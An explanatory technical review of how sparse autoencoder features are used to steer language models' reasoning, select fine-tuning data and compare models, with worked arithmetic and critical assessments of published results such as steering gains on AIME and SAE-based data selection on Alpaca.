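# Using sparse autoencoder features to improve language models: steering, training data, fine-tuning and model comparison

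## What sparse autoencoder features are and how they could improve a model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a language model's internal state as a short list of active features. People can often tell what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it, such as Chinese prose, insults or repetitive passages. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, developed SAEs to inspect models. Recently, many of them have tried other uses: adding a feature to a running model to change its reasoning, using features to choose or write training examples, building features into the training objective, and comparing two models by the features each one activates.

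It is hard to say how much using these features improves a model. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 138 studies and found that differences in design, objective and experimental setting complicate any conclusion about effectiveness. Language models also improve with ordinary training, which needs no dictionary of features, so a gain from features means little until it is compared with the gain from ordinary training.

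### Hidden states and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of the network produces a vector for each token, called its hidden state, which later layers use. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba with about eight billion parameters, has hidden states with 4,096 entries and 36 layers, so it produces 36,000 of these vectors for a text of 1,000 tokens.

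The individual entries of a hidden state seldom mean anything a person can name. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) treats features as directions in the space of hidden states and shows, in very small networks, that more directions than dimensions can fit if they overlap. This overlap causes interference, because a reading along one direction also picks up other features that lie partly along it.

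Sparsity limits interference between overlapping features, because most features are absent from most texts and two overlapping ones are rarely active together. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the smallest possible case, two features that share one dimension. As the features become rarer, a decoder that sets negative values to zero recovers both almost perfectly, while any linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. It is less certain how far the toy results apply to large models, and *Toy Models of Superposition* is cautious about this.

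### Encoding and rebuilding a hidden state

An SAE tries to undo the superposition. Write $x$ for a hidden state with $d$ entries and $n$ for the number of features, with $n$ much larger than $d$. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, brought to large language models, the encoder computes

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big).$$

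The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row per feature, and each row gives a score for how well the hidden state matches that feature. The top-k rule keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets all the others to zero. What remains in $z$ are the feature activations. The decoder then rebuilds the hidden state:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b.$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a vector as long as the hidden state, the decoder direction of one feature. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) offers a handy way to picture the step: the SAE selects $k$ vectors out of $n$ and adds them up, each with its own weight. Training adjusts both matrices and the offset $b$ to make the reconstruction loss small:

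$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2.$$

Earlier SAEs used a penalty on the sum of the activations instead of a top-k rule. The penalty produces sparsity but also shrinks every activation towards zero. *SAEPO* (2026), a reinforcement learning method, uses a newer SAE variant that keeps the largest activations across a whole batch, so some inputs get more features than others.

A small example shows the arithmetic. Take a hidden state with three entries and a dictionary of four features, with directions A = (1, 0, 0), B = (0, 1, 0), C = (0, 0, 1) and D = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Four directions cannot all be perpendicular in three dimensions, and D overlaps with both A and B. Let the encoder use the same four vectors as its rows, let $b$ be zero and let $k$ be 2. For the hidden state (1.3, 1.5, 3.0) the scores are:

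- A: 1.3
- B: 1.5
- C: 3.0
- D: 0.6 × 1.3 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.98

The top-k rule keeps C and D and drops the rest. The decoder returns 3.0 × C + 1.98 × D = (1.188, 1.584, 3.0). The squared error is 0.0196, against a squared length of 12.94 for the original vector, so two numbers and two feature names replace three numbers at a loss of about 0.15%. A, B and C together would have rebuilt the vector exactly, but the top-k rule forces the shorter description. The arithmetic doesn't show that a model with this hidden state uses D in its own computation.

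The loss function rewards accurate reconstruction from few features and has no term for meaning, so people name the features afterwards. They may compare each feature's average activation on two contrasting sets of texts, such as Chinese and English, and take the features that differ most. Or they collect the passages that activate a feature most strongly and ask a language model to describe what the passages share. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat such descriptions as hypotheses to be tested on passages that weren't used to write them.

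Real reconstructions lose more information than the toy one. When Gao and colleagues replaced the hidden states at one layer of GPT-4 with the output of an SAE with 16 million features, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of its pretraining compute. Large SAEs also tend to have many dead features, which never activate. The same team found that up to 90% of features were dead when they took no countermeasures, compared with 7% in their largest SAE when they did.

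### The Qwen-Scope release

Until recently, anyone who wanted to try these methods on a current open model often had to train an SAE first. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) removed that step for seven models in the popular Qwen family. The Qwen team released 14 groups of SAEs for these models, with a separate SAE for every layer.

| Model | Layers | Hidden state size | Features per SAE | Active features (k) |
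|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 2,048 | 32K | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 4,096 | 64K | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 24 | 2,048 | 32K | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 4,096 | 64K | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 5,120 | 80K | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 2,048 | 32K or 128K | 50 (32K), 100 (128K) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 40 | 2,048 | 32K or 128K | 50 (32K), 100 (128K) |

The last two are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a fraction of their weights. The team added wider SAEs for these models to catch finer distinctions. For Qwen3-8B the expansion factor is 16, so 4,096 dimensions become 65,536 features. With $k$ at 50, fewer than one feature in a thousand is active on any token. Each SAE's two matrices of 65,536 by 4,096 hold about 537 million numbers in total. A set for all 36 layers holds about 19 billion, more than twice the size of the model.

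The team trained the SAEs on hidden states from its own pretraining data. It filtered out extreme activations, which in the two Qwen3 dense models came mostly from the first token of a text. It also added a second loss term to prevent dead features, and almost all the SAEs ended up with a negligible share of them. Six of the seven models are base models, which have only been through pretraining. The seventh, Qwen3.5-27B, had also been trained to follow instructions.

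### What a feature can supply

The simplest way to use a feature is to measure its activation on a text. An engineer can run a candidate training example through the model and the SAE, see which features activate and how strongly, and use that to select, group or discard the example. Engineers can also compare activations on two benchmarks, or in a model before and after fine-tuning. During training, the objective can include a penalty on the activation of an unwanted feature. *SAEPO* uses activations during training to determine which tokens of an answer should get credit for its success.

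The decoder direction makes steering possible. Steering changes the hidden state while the model runs and leaves the weights alone:

$$h' = h + \alpha d,$$

where $d$ is the direction of the feature and $\alpha$ sets the strength, positive to amplify and negative to suppress. In the toy example, suppose that C stands for Chinese text and somebody wants it gone. Subtracting 3.0 × C from the original state gives (1.3, 1.5, 0). Deleting C from the list of features and decoding what is left would give (1.188, 1.584, 0), which carries the reconstruction error along with the intended change. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend the first kind of edit for this reason, since otherwise an experimenter cannot separate the effect of the feature from damage by the SAE. Even a clean edit may push the hidden state somewhere it would never go by itself.

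A third quantity comes from training. The gradient at a hidden state is a vector that gives how the training objective would change if that state moved a little. If the gradient for some example is (0.3, 0.4, −0.1), its projection onto D is 0.5 and its projection onto C is −0.1, so the training signal at that point runs mostly along D. Jing, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Teach the Way It Thinks*, compute this at scale in a method they call SAERL. For each maths problem they let a small model write eight answers and take the gradient $\gamma_{r,t}$ at every token $t$ of every answer $r$. They project it onto all the decoder directions, the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ scaled to length one, and keep the 128 largest values. Then they average, first over the tokens of each answer and then over the eight answers:

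$$q = \underset{\text{answers } r}{\mathrm{mean}}\;\;\underset{\text{tokens } t}{\mathrm{mean}}\;\;\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{dec}}^{\top}\,\gamma_{r,t}\big).$$

Once the vector is cut further to 256 features and its signs are removed, its length measures how strong a training signal the problem offers. The angle between two problems' vectors indicates whether the second would repeat what the first already teaches. Activations alone cannot show this, because a problem can activate a feature strongly without providing a signal to change the model.

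Feature coverage, finally, belongs to a whole dataset. It is the share of a chosen set of features $\mathcal{T}$ that at least one example activates:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\mathcal{D}) = \frac{\text{number of features in } \mathcal{T} \text{ that some example in } \mathcal{D} \text{ activates}}{|\mathcal{T}|}.$$

If one text activates C and D and another activates A and D, together they cover three of the four toy features, and the missing feature, B, suggests what to write next. *Less is Enough* (2026) bases a method for synthesising data on this idea. It argues that older measures of diversity miss the features that matter for the task because they compare wording or general-purpose text embeddings. However, coverage counts a feature the same whether it activates once faintly or a thousand times strongly. A feature can also stay inactive when its subject is in the data, because a more specialised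 feature sometimes activates in its place.

### The standard methods to beat

Most improvement after pretraining comes from two kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example inputs paired with desired outputs, to make those outputs more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers and a program checks them, for instance by comparing the final number with the known solution. Training then rewards correct answers, which makes them more likely.

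The usual algorithm for the second kind in the SAE literature is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older methods train a second network to estimate how good an answer one should expect, and GRPO saves that expense by sampling several answers to the same problem and comparing them with each other. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward $r_i$ and divides by the standard deviation:

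$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a problem and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the model's output becomes more like the answers marked correct and less like the others. If all eight are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward.

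LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces the computing resources that either kind of training needs. It freezes the original weights, adds the product of two narrow matrices to a weight matrix, and trains only those two matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix and a rank of 16, this means training 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.8% as many.

Methods that use SAE features should be compared with other baselines as well as with SFT and GRPO. Steering with SAE features has to work better than steering with the difference between average hidden states, which doesn't require an SAE. Ordering problems by predicted difficulty has to work better than ordering them by the difficulty labels that came with the dataset.

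### Benchmarks and capability uplift

A handful of tests recur in the experiments, most of them mathematical because a program can check the answers:

- GSM8K has grade-school word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic, 1,319 of them in its test set.
- AMC takes its questions from the American Mathematics Competitions for school students, often the 2023 round (AMC23).
- MATH500 is a selection of 500 problems from MATH, a larger collection of competition mathematics.
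- AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the next stage for the best AMC entrants, with 30 problems a year.
- GPQA asks multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry at graduate level.

Jing and colleagues rank GSM8K and AMC23 as the easiest of their benchmarks, MATH500 as intermediate and AIME as the hardest. Their results do not quite follow that order, since Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 71.4% on MATH500 but only 53.4% on AMC23 after ordinary GRPO.

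Capability uplift means a gain in task performance, or the same performance with fewer resources, beyond what the best comparable standard method gives. The comparison matters because nearly any extra training on mathematics will raise a small model's mathematics score, and only the gain beyond that should be credited to the features. Lamsiyah and colleagues propose a similar scale for claims of control over a task. They rank a few chosen examples of success as weak evidence and an improvement over some baseline as moderate evidence. Stronger evidence requires matched baselines and checks on side effects, robustness and persistence.

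Jing and colleagues' experiment includes both parts of the definition. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 52.6% over six benchmarks with their selection and ordering of problems, against 49.5% for plain GRPO and 50.6% for the best rival method at that model size. The gain is modest, and some of it rests on very few problems. The rise on AIME from 30.0% to 36.7% amounts to two more problems out of 30, with a problem counted as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds.

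The same run also reached a fixed target accuracy in 310 training steps on average, compared with 537 for GRPO. This is a saving in training steps rather than a new ability, and the overall saving depends on which computation is counted. Selecting the data took 32.6 GPU hours, less than either of two competing gradient-based methods. Training the two SAEs that SAERL uses took another 468 hours on a different type of GPU, which the comparison excludes because it only has to be done once. That is fair where a public SAE exists. Qwen-Scope now covers one of the two models, Qwen3-1.7B, but not Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, whose SAE took 352 of those hours to train.

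Correcting a defect is another kind of result. Multilingual models sometimes switch to the wrong language partway through an answer, and *Qwen-Scope* reports a way to train against the features involved. Users notice this fault, so developers have good reason to fix it. But it appeared in fewer than 1% of responses from the Qwen models that the team had fine-tuned in the ordinary way, so eliminating it may not help a model solve any more problems on MATH500 or GPQA.

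## Steering a model's reasoning while it runs

Steering is the least compute-intensive way to test whether a feature can improve a model, because it requires no training run. An experimenter amplifies the feature and counts the model's correct answers. The experiments on reasoning mostly use small open models, many of which write a long chain of thought, the reasoning text before the final answer. Researchers hope that a model will be right more often if it checks its work more often or tries a second approach.

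### From contrasting texts to a steered answer

The procedure begins by comparing feature activations on two sets of texts, one with the wanted behaviour and one without. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If a feature's peak activation averages 3 in reasoning texts and 1 in other texts, with a standard deviation of 2, its d is 1. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language Model Steering* (Xie, 2025) instead compares prompts that contain the same maths problems with and without eight worked examples in front. It selects features that are often among the strongest only when the examples are present.

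Sometimes a single bad answer is enough to find the feature to steer. When a Qwen3 model replied to an English prompt partly in Chinese, *Qwen-Scope* ranked the features by their activation on that reply and found a strongly active Chinese-language feature. Suppressing it produced a reply in English. However, both of the paper's steering examples concern language and style, and it reports no maths score for either.

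Next come the layer and the strength. There is no agreed rule for the layer: Xie steers about four-fifths of the way through the model, while *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) uses the last layer. For the strength, several teams scale the decoder direction $d$ by the largest activation $f^{\max}$ that the feature reaches on a sample of text:

$$h' = h + \gamma\, f^{\max} d.$$

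This is the earlier steering formula with $\alpha = \gamma f^{\max}$. Scaling by $f^{\max}$, the feature's strongest activation in the sample, makes values of $\gamma$ comparable between features. With $\gamma = 2$ and a peak activation of 5, steering adds ten times the decoder direction at every token, including those where the feature would normally be inactive.

### Reasoning features in a distilled DeepSeek model

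*I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) applied this to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek made this model by fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on reasoning written by its much larger model, R1. The team trained an SAE with 65,536 features on layer 19, about 60% of the way through the model, using a billion tokens, half from chat and half from reasoning.

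To find the features involved in reasoning, the team first built a vocabulary of ten words, including "wait", "maybe", "however" and "alternatively". They compared how often words occur in R1's solutions and in reference solutions to the same problems, filtered out most words common in books, and chose the ten from the rest. To check that these words matter, they stopped the model from writing any of them, and its score on AIME 2024 fell from 53.3% to 20.0%. When they banned ten random words instead, the score averaged 48.6%.

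They then gave every feature a ReasonScore:

$$\mathrm{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu_i^{\text{near}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\text{near}}}\,H_i^{\,0.7} \;-\; \frac{\mu_i^{\text{far}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\text{far}}}.$$

Here $\mu_i^{\text{near}}$ is the average activation of feature $i$ close to a vocabulary word, from two tokens before it to three after, and $\mu_i^{\text{far}}$ is its average everywhere else. Each fraction is the feature's share of all activation in that region. The factor $H_i$ is an entropy, scaled from 0 to 1, that measures how evenly the feature activates across the ten words. If a feature activates equally around all ten, $H = 1$ and its first term is unchanged. If it activates around "wait" alone, $H = 0$ and the first term is zero. A feature split evenly between two of the words has $H = 0.30$, which reduces the first term to about 43% of its full value. The score therefore rules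 out features that detect a single word, but a feature that responds to several can still score high.

The team read the passages that activate each of the 200 highest-scoring features and judged 46 of the features to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They then steered with each of the 46 on MATH500, and most did not help. Nine raised accuracy by at least half a point, 29 changed it little or lowered it by up to two points, and eight lowered it by as much as four points.

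The full evaluation tested the nine best features and feature 3942, which had shortened the answers with almost no loss of accuracy. The model answered each problem four times, and the team scored the majority answer. The published results cover seven of the ten features, all with $\gamma = 2$. Without steering, the model scored 53.3% on AIME 2024 with about 12,400 tokens of reasoning per answer, 93.2% on MATH500 with 3,900, and 50.0% on GPQA's 198-question Diamond subset with 7,900. The table gives the change from those figures, in percentage points for accuracy and in percent for length.

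| Feature amplified | AIME 2024 | Length | MATH500 | Length | GPQA | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3942 | +3.4 | −10% | −0.2 | −13% | −3.5 | −15% |
| 4395 | +3.4 | +19% | +2.2 | +5% | +2.0 | +8% |
| 16441 | +6.7 | +13% | +1.8 | +5% | +4.0 | +5% |
| 16778 | +3.4 | +14% | +0.8 | +21% | +1.0 | +14% |
| 25953 | +6.7 | +3% | +1.0 | +8% | +3.0 | +3% |
| 46691 | +3.4 | +13% | +1.0 | +8% | +4.0 | +1% |
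| 61104 | +13.4 | −3% | +1.8 | −8% | +3.0 | −5% |

Steering with six of the seven features improved the model's scores on all three benchmarks. The largest gain was 13.4 points on AIME, with the uncertainty feature 61104. That is four more problems out of 30, and chance alone can produce large swings on a test that short. The gains on GPQA range from one to four points, or two to eight more questions.

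For the word-ban test, the team reports the same three accuracies and lengths for the unsteered model, but labels the accuracies as those of single answers rather than majority votes. One of the two labels is probably wrong. If the baseline above comes from single answers, only the steered model had the benefit of voting, which usually raises accuracy by itself.

### Whether longer reasoning explains the gain

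On MATH500, steering with feature 4395 improved performance by 2.2 points while making answers only 5% longer. Steering with feature 16778 made answers 20.5% longer but improved performance by 0.8 points. The abstract reports the 2.2% gain alongside the 20.5% increase in length, though they come from different features. This pairing could suggest that steering works just by making answers longer, since reasoning models often do better when they write more before answering.

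The other results in the table support the same conclusion. Of the six features that helped on all three benchmarks, feature 16778 had the longest answers on average but the smallest gains on MATH500 and GPQA. Feature 61104 had the largest gain on AIME, but it made answers 3% to 8% shorter on all three benchmarks, so length alone cannot explain its result.

The question remains open for the other five features because the only baseline is the model without steering. A fair control would make the unsteered model write equally long answers in another way, such as adding "Wait" whenever it tries to stop. Ma and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple changes of this kind to a model's wording and output length substantially raised scores on reasoning benchmarks. A second control would add a random direction of the same size. Without these controls, the experiment shows that some directions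 can raise this model's scores, but not that the SAE was needed to find them.

### Reasoning features or word detectors

Reasoning text differs from other text in vocabulary as well as logic, so a feature that separates the two may only be detecting words. To test for this, Ma and colleagues count a feature as a reasoning feature only if it meets three conditions: it activates much more on reasoning than on other text, it stays inactive on other text that merely contains typical reasoning phrases, and it stays active when the reasoning is rewritten in different words.

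They have a theoretical reason to expect failures. In their simplified model, a hidden state during reasoning has one part that is always the same, such as the signal for "wait", and another part of strength $b$ that varies across $m$ dimensions with the phrasing and the steps. A sparsity penalty $\lambda$ charges for every coordinate in use. The constant part needs one coordinate and survives with a small loss. The expected share of the varying part that survives is at most

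$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{m}}{2b}.$$

When $\lambda$ is half of $b$, up to 48% of the varying part can remain if it has 16 dimensions, but less than 0.01% can remain if it has 256. The model assumes one dictionary entry per dimension and leaves out how real SAEs train. Ma and colleagues offer it as motivation for their experiments.

The first experiment tested whether inserting particular words into a text activates the features. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset, the team took the 100 features with the highest Cohen's d and found the tokens that most activate each one. They put a few of these tokens into ordinary web text and measured whether the feature's activation rose. They also inserted two- and three-token phrases, and tokens together with the words that usually precede them. They then classified each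 feature by the largest effect from any type of insertion.

Between 45% and 90% of the features responded, counting effects as small as d = 0.2. In the 14 combinations that the main text lists, 23% to 66% of features showed large effects (d of at least 0.8). In Galichin and colleagues' own SAE, 77% of the candidates responded on one dataset, 46% with large effects, and 59% responded on the other, 25% with large effects.

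The second experiment tested features that hadn't responded to inserted words, up to 20 from each of those 14 combinations. Gemini 3 Pro, a language model from Google, proposed what each feature detects and then looked for counterexamples to the idea that it detects reasoning. It had up to ten rounds to write three non-reasoning texts that brought the feature to at least half of its peak activation. In the same rounds, it also had to paraphrase reasoning that had strongly activated the feature, and find three paraphrases that brought activation below 5% of the peak. Gemini classified none of the 248 features as genuine reasoning features. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

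No feature passed, which is striking, but the test is very hard. A language model with ten attempts can probably find a few odd exceptions for many useful features, and the main text describes no control that puts a known sound feature through the same process. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by contrast. Reasoning may be spread over many features, or a feature may respond partly to words and partly to reasoning.

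Galichin and colleagues do not respond to these tests in their published paper. The tests do not settle what the paper's 46 features represent, because Ma and colleagues selected their own candidates from the same SAE, using Cohen's d instead of ReasonScore. Galichin and colleagues also report a result that is hard to explain if the features only detect words. They trained an SAE on the base Llama model, then adapted it in stages to the reasoning model and to reasoning text. None of the 46 features was in the first SAE, and only 4% appeared when the base model processed reasoning text. With both the reasoning model and reasoning text, 60% or 51% appeared, depending on the order of the stages. Pure word detectors should also have appeared when the base model processed the same text. However, the team counted a feature as present only if its direction closely matched one in the new SAE, and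 they acknowledge that this can miss a feature whose direction rotated during fine-tuning.

Ma and colleagues also ran a small steering experiment on Gemma-3-12B, one of Google's open models. They amplified the three features with the highest Cohen's d at one layer, again with $\gamma = 2$.

| Feature amplified | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
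| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

Five of the six scores in the table fell, one of them by 24 points, even though the abstract calls the changes minimal. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Two of the steered versions scored below that, and they may have stopped producing usable answers. This is not a failed replication of the DeepSeek result, because the model and the features were different and nobody first screened dozens of candidate features for the few that help.

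Steering with a feature can improve a model's answers even if the feature only detects a word. For example, amplifying a feature that detects "wait" might make a model double-check its arithmetic and get more answers right. But if the feature only makes the model write certain words, an engineer could put those words in the prompt instead of using an SAE.

### Single words, activation differences and prompts

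Xie tested that possibility directly on the two- and nine-billion-parameter Gemma-2 base models, which often answer a maths problem without working through it. Besides an SAE feature, Xie steered with the activation difference, which is the average hidden state when the prompt includes worked examples minus the average when it doesn't. Each kind of steering tended to make the model open its answer with a particular word, so Xie also tried adding just that word to the prompt. SVAMP is another set of short arithmetic word problems, and an answer counts as correct here if it contains the right number anywhere.

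| Method | 2B, GSM8K | 9B, GSM8K | 9B, SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 5.8% | 22.4% | 64.7% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 11.4% | 44.4% | 61.2% |
| Activation difference | 13.0% | 58.7% | 56.0% |
| The word "If" (2B) or "First" (9B) | 16.4% | 58.2% | 57.4% |
| SAE feature | 18.9% | 52.2% | 70.8% |
| The word "Since" (2B) or "to" (9B) | 18.4% | 51.6% | 68.3% |
| Eight worked examples | 27.3% | 69.7% | 80.6% |

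Compared with no steering, steering with the SAE feature more than triples the smaller model's score on GSM8K and more than doubles the larger one's. Counting two further datasets, it also beats the activation difference in seven of eight comparisons. The exception is the larger model on GSM8K, where the activation difference scores 6.5 points higher.

But adding one word to the prompt does almost as well as the SAE feature. The two score within 0.7 points of each other in all of the same eight comparisons except one on SVAMP, where the feature leads by 2.5 points. Xie concludes that a trigger word may be enough to bring out the reasoning ability these models already have. Including eight worked examples in the prompt does much better than any form of steering, although the longer prompts take more compute to run. The steering directions came from prompts with such examples, but reducing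 the examples to one vector lost much of their benefit. Xie did not steer the instruction-tuned version of the larger model on maths, because its fine-tuning already includes step-by-step reasoning. Most models in use today have also had that kind of training, so they already have the largest gains shown in the table.

No method was best on every formatting task. For answers in JSON, steering with the activation difference reached 97.6% compliance, compared with 67.1% for adding the word "JSON" to the end of the prompt and 43.9% for steering with the best SAE feature. For answers in capital letters, an SAE feature did best at 81.6%, followed by a written instruction at 70.1% and the activation difference at 65.5%.

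Wu and colleagues (2025) made the comparison more systematically with AxBench, a benchmark for the simpler task of getting a model to work a given concept into its answers. A prompt for this can simply tell the model to always mention baseball. They found that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Later work has argued that poor choice of features was part of the problem. Arad and colleagues (2025) proposed choosing features by their effect on the model's output, because the texts that activate a feature can be a poor guide to what it does when amplified. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) matches features to concepts using labelled datasets instead of descriptions written by a language model, and finds SAEs substantially better at steering than Wu and colleagues had reported, though still worse than prompting on AxBench.

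Steering vectors for reasoning don't need an SAE either. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) compares 100 reasoning chains from DeepSeek-R1 with 100 answers from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that answers more directly. From these it lists behaviours, such as testing an idea on an example, and uses them as targets for steering R1's smaller distilled models. An SAE provides a ready-made set of directions, including some that nobody thought to look for, but an experimenter who can already name a behaviour can find a direction for it by contrasting two sets of text.

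### What goes wrong

Too much strength destroys the output. When Xie steered the two-billion-parameter Gemma with a constant coefficient of 600, it wrote "Since Since Since" and never got to the problem. A coefficient of 200 left some accuracy but still did badly. Xie's solution was to let the strength decay with each new token $t$:

$$\alpha_t = \alpha\left(\frac{1}{1+\omega t}\right)^{k}.$$

With Xie's settings for the larger model, $\alpha = 400$, $\omega = 0.5$ and $k = 3$, the coefficient falls to 119 at the second token and to 3.2 by the ninth. So nearly all of the steering happens in the first few words, which helps explain why a single word has the same effect.

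A steering strength that is safe for one model may be wrong for another. Galichin and colleagues tried values of $\gamma$ from 1 to 8 and found that 1 to 3 worked best. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), which steers without an SAE, finds that the same distilled Llama model is unusually sensitive to the strength. A value of 2 worked on the Llama model but came with large losses on Gemma-3-12B.

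Side effects are common even when the output stays fluent. Feature 3942 shortened the DeepSeek model's answers by 13% on MATH500 and lowered its score there by only 0.2 points, but it lowered the GPQA score by 3.5 points. Steering Gemma-2-9B with the activation difference raised its GSM8K score by 36 points but lowered its SVAMP score by nearly nine. A feature's label is little help in predicting its effects. Among Xie's features, one labelled as related to JSON produced no valid JSON, and the one that worked best for capital letters is labelled as relating to rules in user agreements.

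Choosing settings on the same benchmark used to report results can also inflate those results. Galichin and colleagues used MATH500 to set the strength and to pick nine features out of 46, then reported MATH500 results for six of those nine. Some of the nine will have scored well by luck, so those gains are probably too high. AIME and GPQA are better evidence because they weren't used in the selection, although singling out feature 61104 for its AIME score is again picking the best of ten. Xie's main results have a similar problem, since they repeat the scores from the trials that identified the best decay settings, 52.16% on GSM8K ($k = 3$) and 70.80% on SVAMP ($k = 4$).

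Other experiments use separate data for tuning and testing. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) finds its features with 1,000 problems from the GSM8K training set. It chooses one layer, one feature and one steering strength per model on a validation split, then uses the same settings for GSM8K's test set, GPQA and a logic task. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* validates on AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 and tests on GPQA and AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. It mainly measures whether steering makes a model switch to the intended reasoning strategy, and a model can switch and still get the answer wrong.

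## Choosing examples for supervised fine-tuning

Features can also help an engineer choose what a model trains on. Alpaca, a popular dataset for teaching a model to follow instructions, has about 52,000 examples, and UltraChat has 200,000. Earlier work showed that 1,000 well-chosen examples can be enough for competitive results, so a good way of choosing them could save most of the training compute.

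There are two opposite ideas about how to use SAE features to choose examples. One is coverage, which favours examples with features missing from the subset chosen so far, and the other is prominence, which favours examples that strongly activate the features most typical of the whole dataset. To be worth using, either method has to beat a random subset, which takes no computation, and simple rules such as taking the longest examples.

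### Adding features the subset lacks

Yang, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder*, trained an SAE with 131,072 features on hidden states from the end of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They count a feature as present in an example if its activation exceeds 10. Their main algorithm, SAE-GreedSelect, works as follows:

1. Sort the examples by the length of the instruction, longest first.
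2. Start with an empty subset and an empty set of covered features.
3. Go down the list and add each example that activates at least one uncovered feature, then mark all its features as covered.
4. If the list ends before the subset is full, empty the set of covered features and go through the remaining examples again.

Suppose four examples, in order of length, activate the features {A, C}, {A}, {C, D} and {B}. The algorithm adds the first example, skips the second because A is already covered, and adds the third and fourth because D and B are new. If the budget is four examples, a second pass starts with nothing covered and adds the skipped example. The algorithm treats an example with one new feature the same as one with fifty, so the selection depends heavily on the ordering by length.

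SAE-SimScale, a variant for larger subsets, adds an example if its overlap with the features already covered is below 80%. The published rule calculates overlap as the number of shared features divided by the number of covered features. The covered set soon becomes larger than any single example's set of features, after which almost every example would pass and the variant would select little more than the longest instructions. Its scores differ from those of the longest instructions, so the team's code may use a different rule.

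The team fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on subsets of Alpaca and of WizardLM, a set of 70,000 instructions that are more complex than Alpaca's. They tested the fine-tuned models on IFEval, which uses instructions that a program can check, such as "mention a keyword three times". The table gives the percentage of individual instructions followed, under the more lenient of IFEval's two scoring rules.

| Selection method | Alpaca, 1,000 | Alpaca, 3,000 | Alpaca, 5,000 | WizardLM, 1,000 | WizardLM, 3,000 | WizardLM, 5,000 |
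|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest responses | 34.5 | 37.1 | 36.8 | 40.3 | 43.5 | 45.0 |
| Longest instructions | 35.4 | 43.3 | 42.0 | 38.6 | 45.1 | 47.7 |
| Diversity of intention tags | 30.3 | 35.3 | – | 41.1 | 46.2 | 47.4 |
| Diversity of embeddings | 33.0 | 36.5 | 37.9 | 38.3 | 44.5 | 46.4 |
| SAE-GreedSelect | 44.9 | 43.7 | 39.0 | 40.1 | 51.0 | 48.2 |
| SAE-SimScale | 37.4 | 42.9 | 43.7 | 41.3 | 44.2 | 48.4 |

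In each column, one of the two SAE methods selects the best-scoring subset, though not always the same method. Training on all the data still scores higher, at 48.7% for Alpaca and 52.0% for WizardLM. The subset that comes closest, about 4% of WizardLM, scores 51.0%.

Yang and colleagues did not test a random subset, so the table cannot show how much any of these methods improves on random selection. They do cite a paper by Xia and colleagues (2024) whose title calls random selection "almost all you need".

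Choosing the longest instructions is the most useful baseline here, because GreedSelect goes through the same list and uses features only to decide what to skip. As the subset grows, using features changes the score by +9.5, +0.4 and −3.0 points on Alpaca, and by +1.4, +5.9 and +0.5 points on WizardLM. Even the largest gain is doubtful, because elsewhere in the paper GreedSelect scores 37.5% with 1,000 Alpaca examples in what appears to be the same setup, which would reduce the gain from 9.5 points to 2.2.

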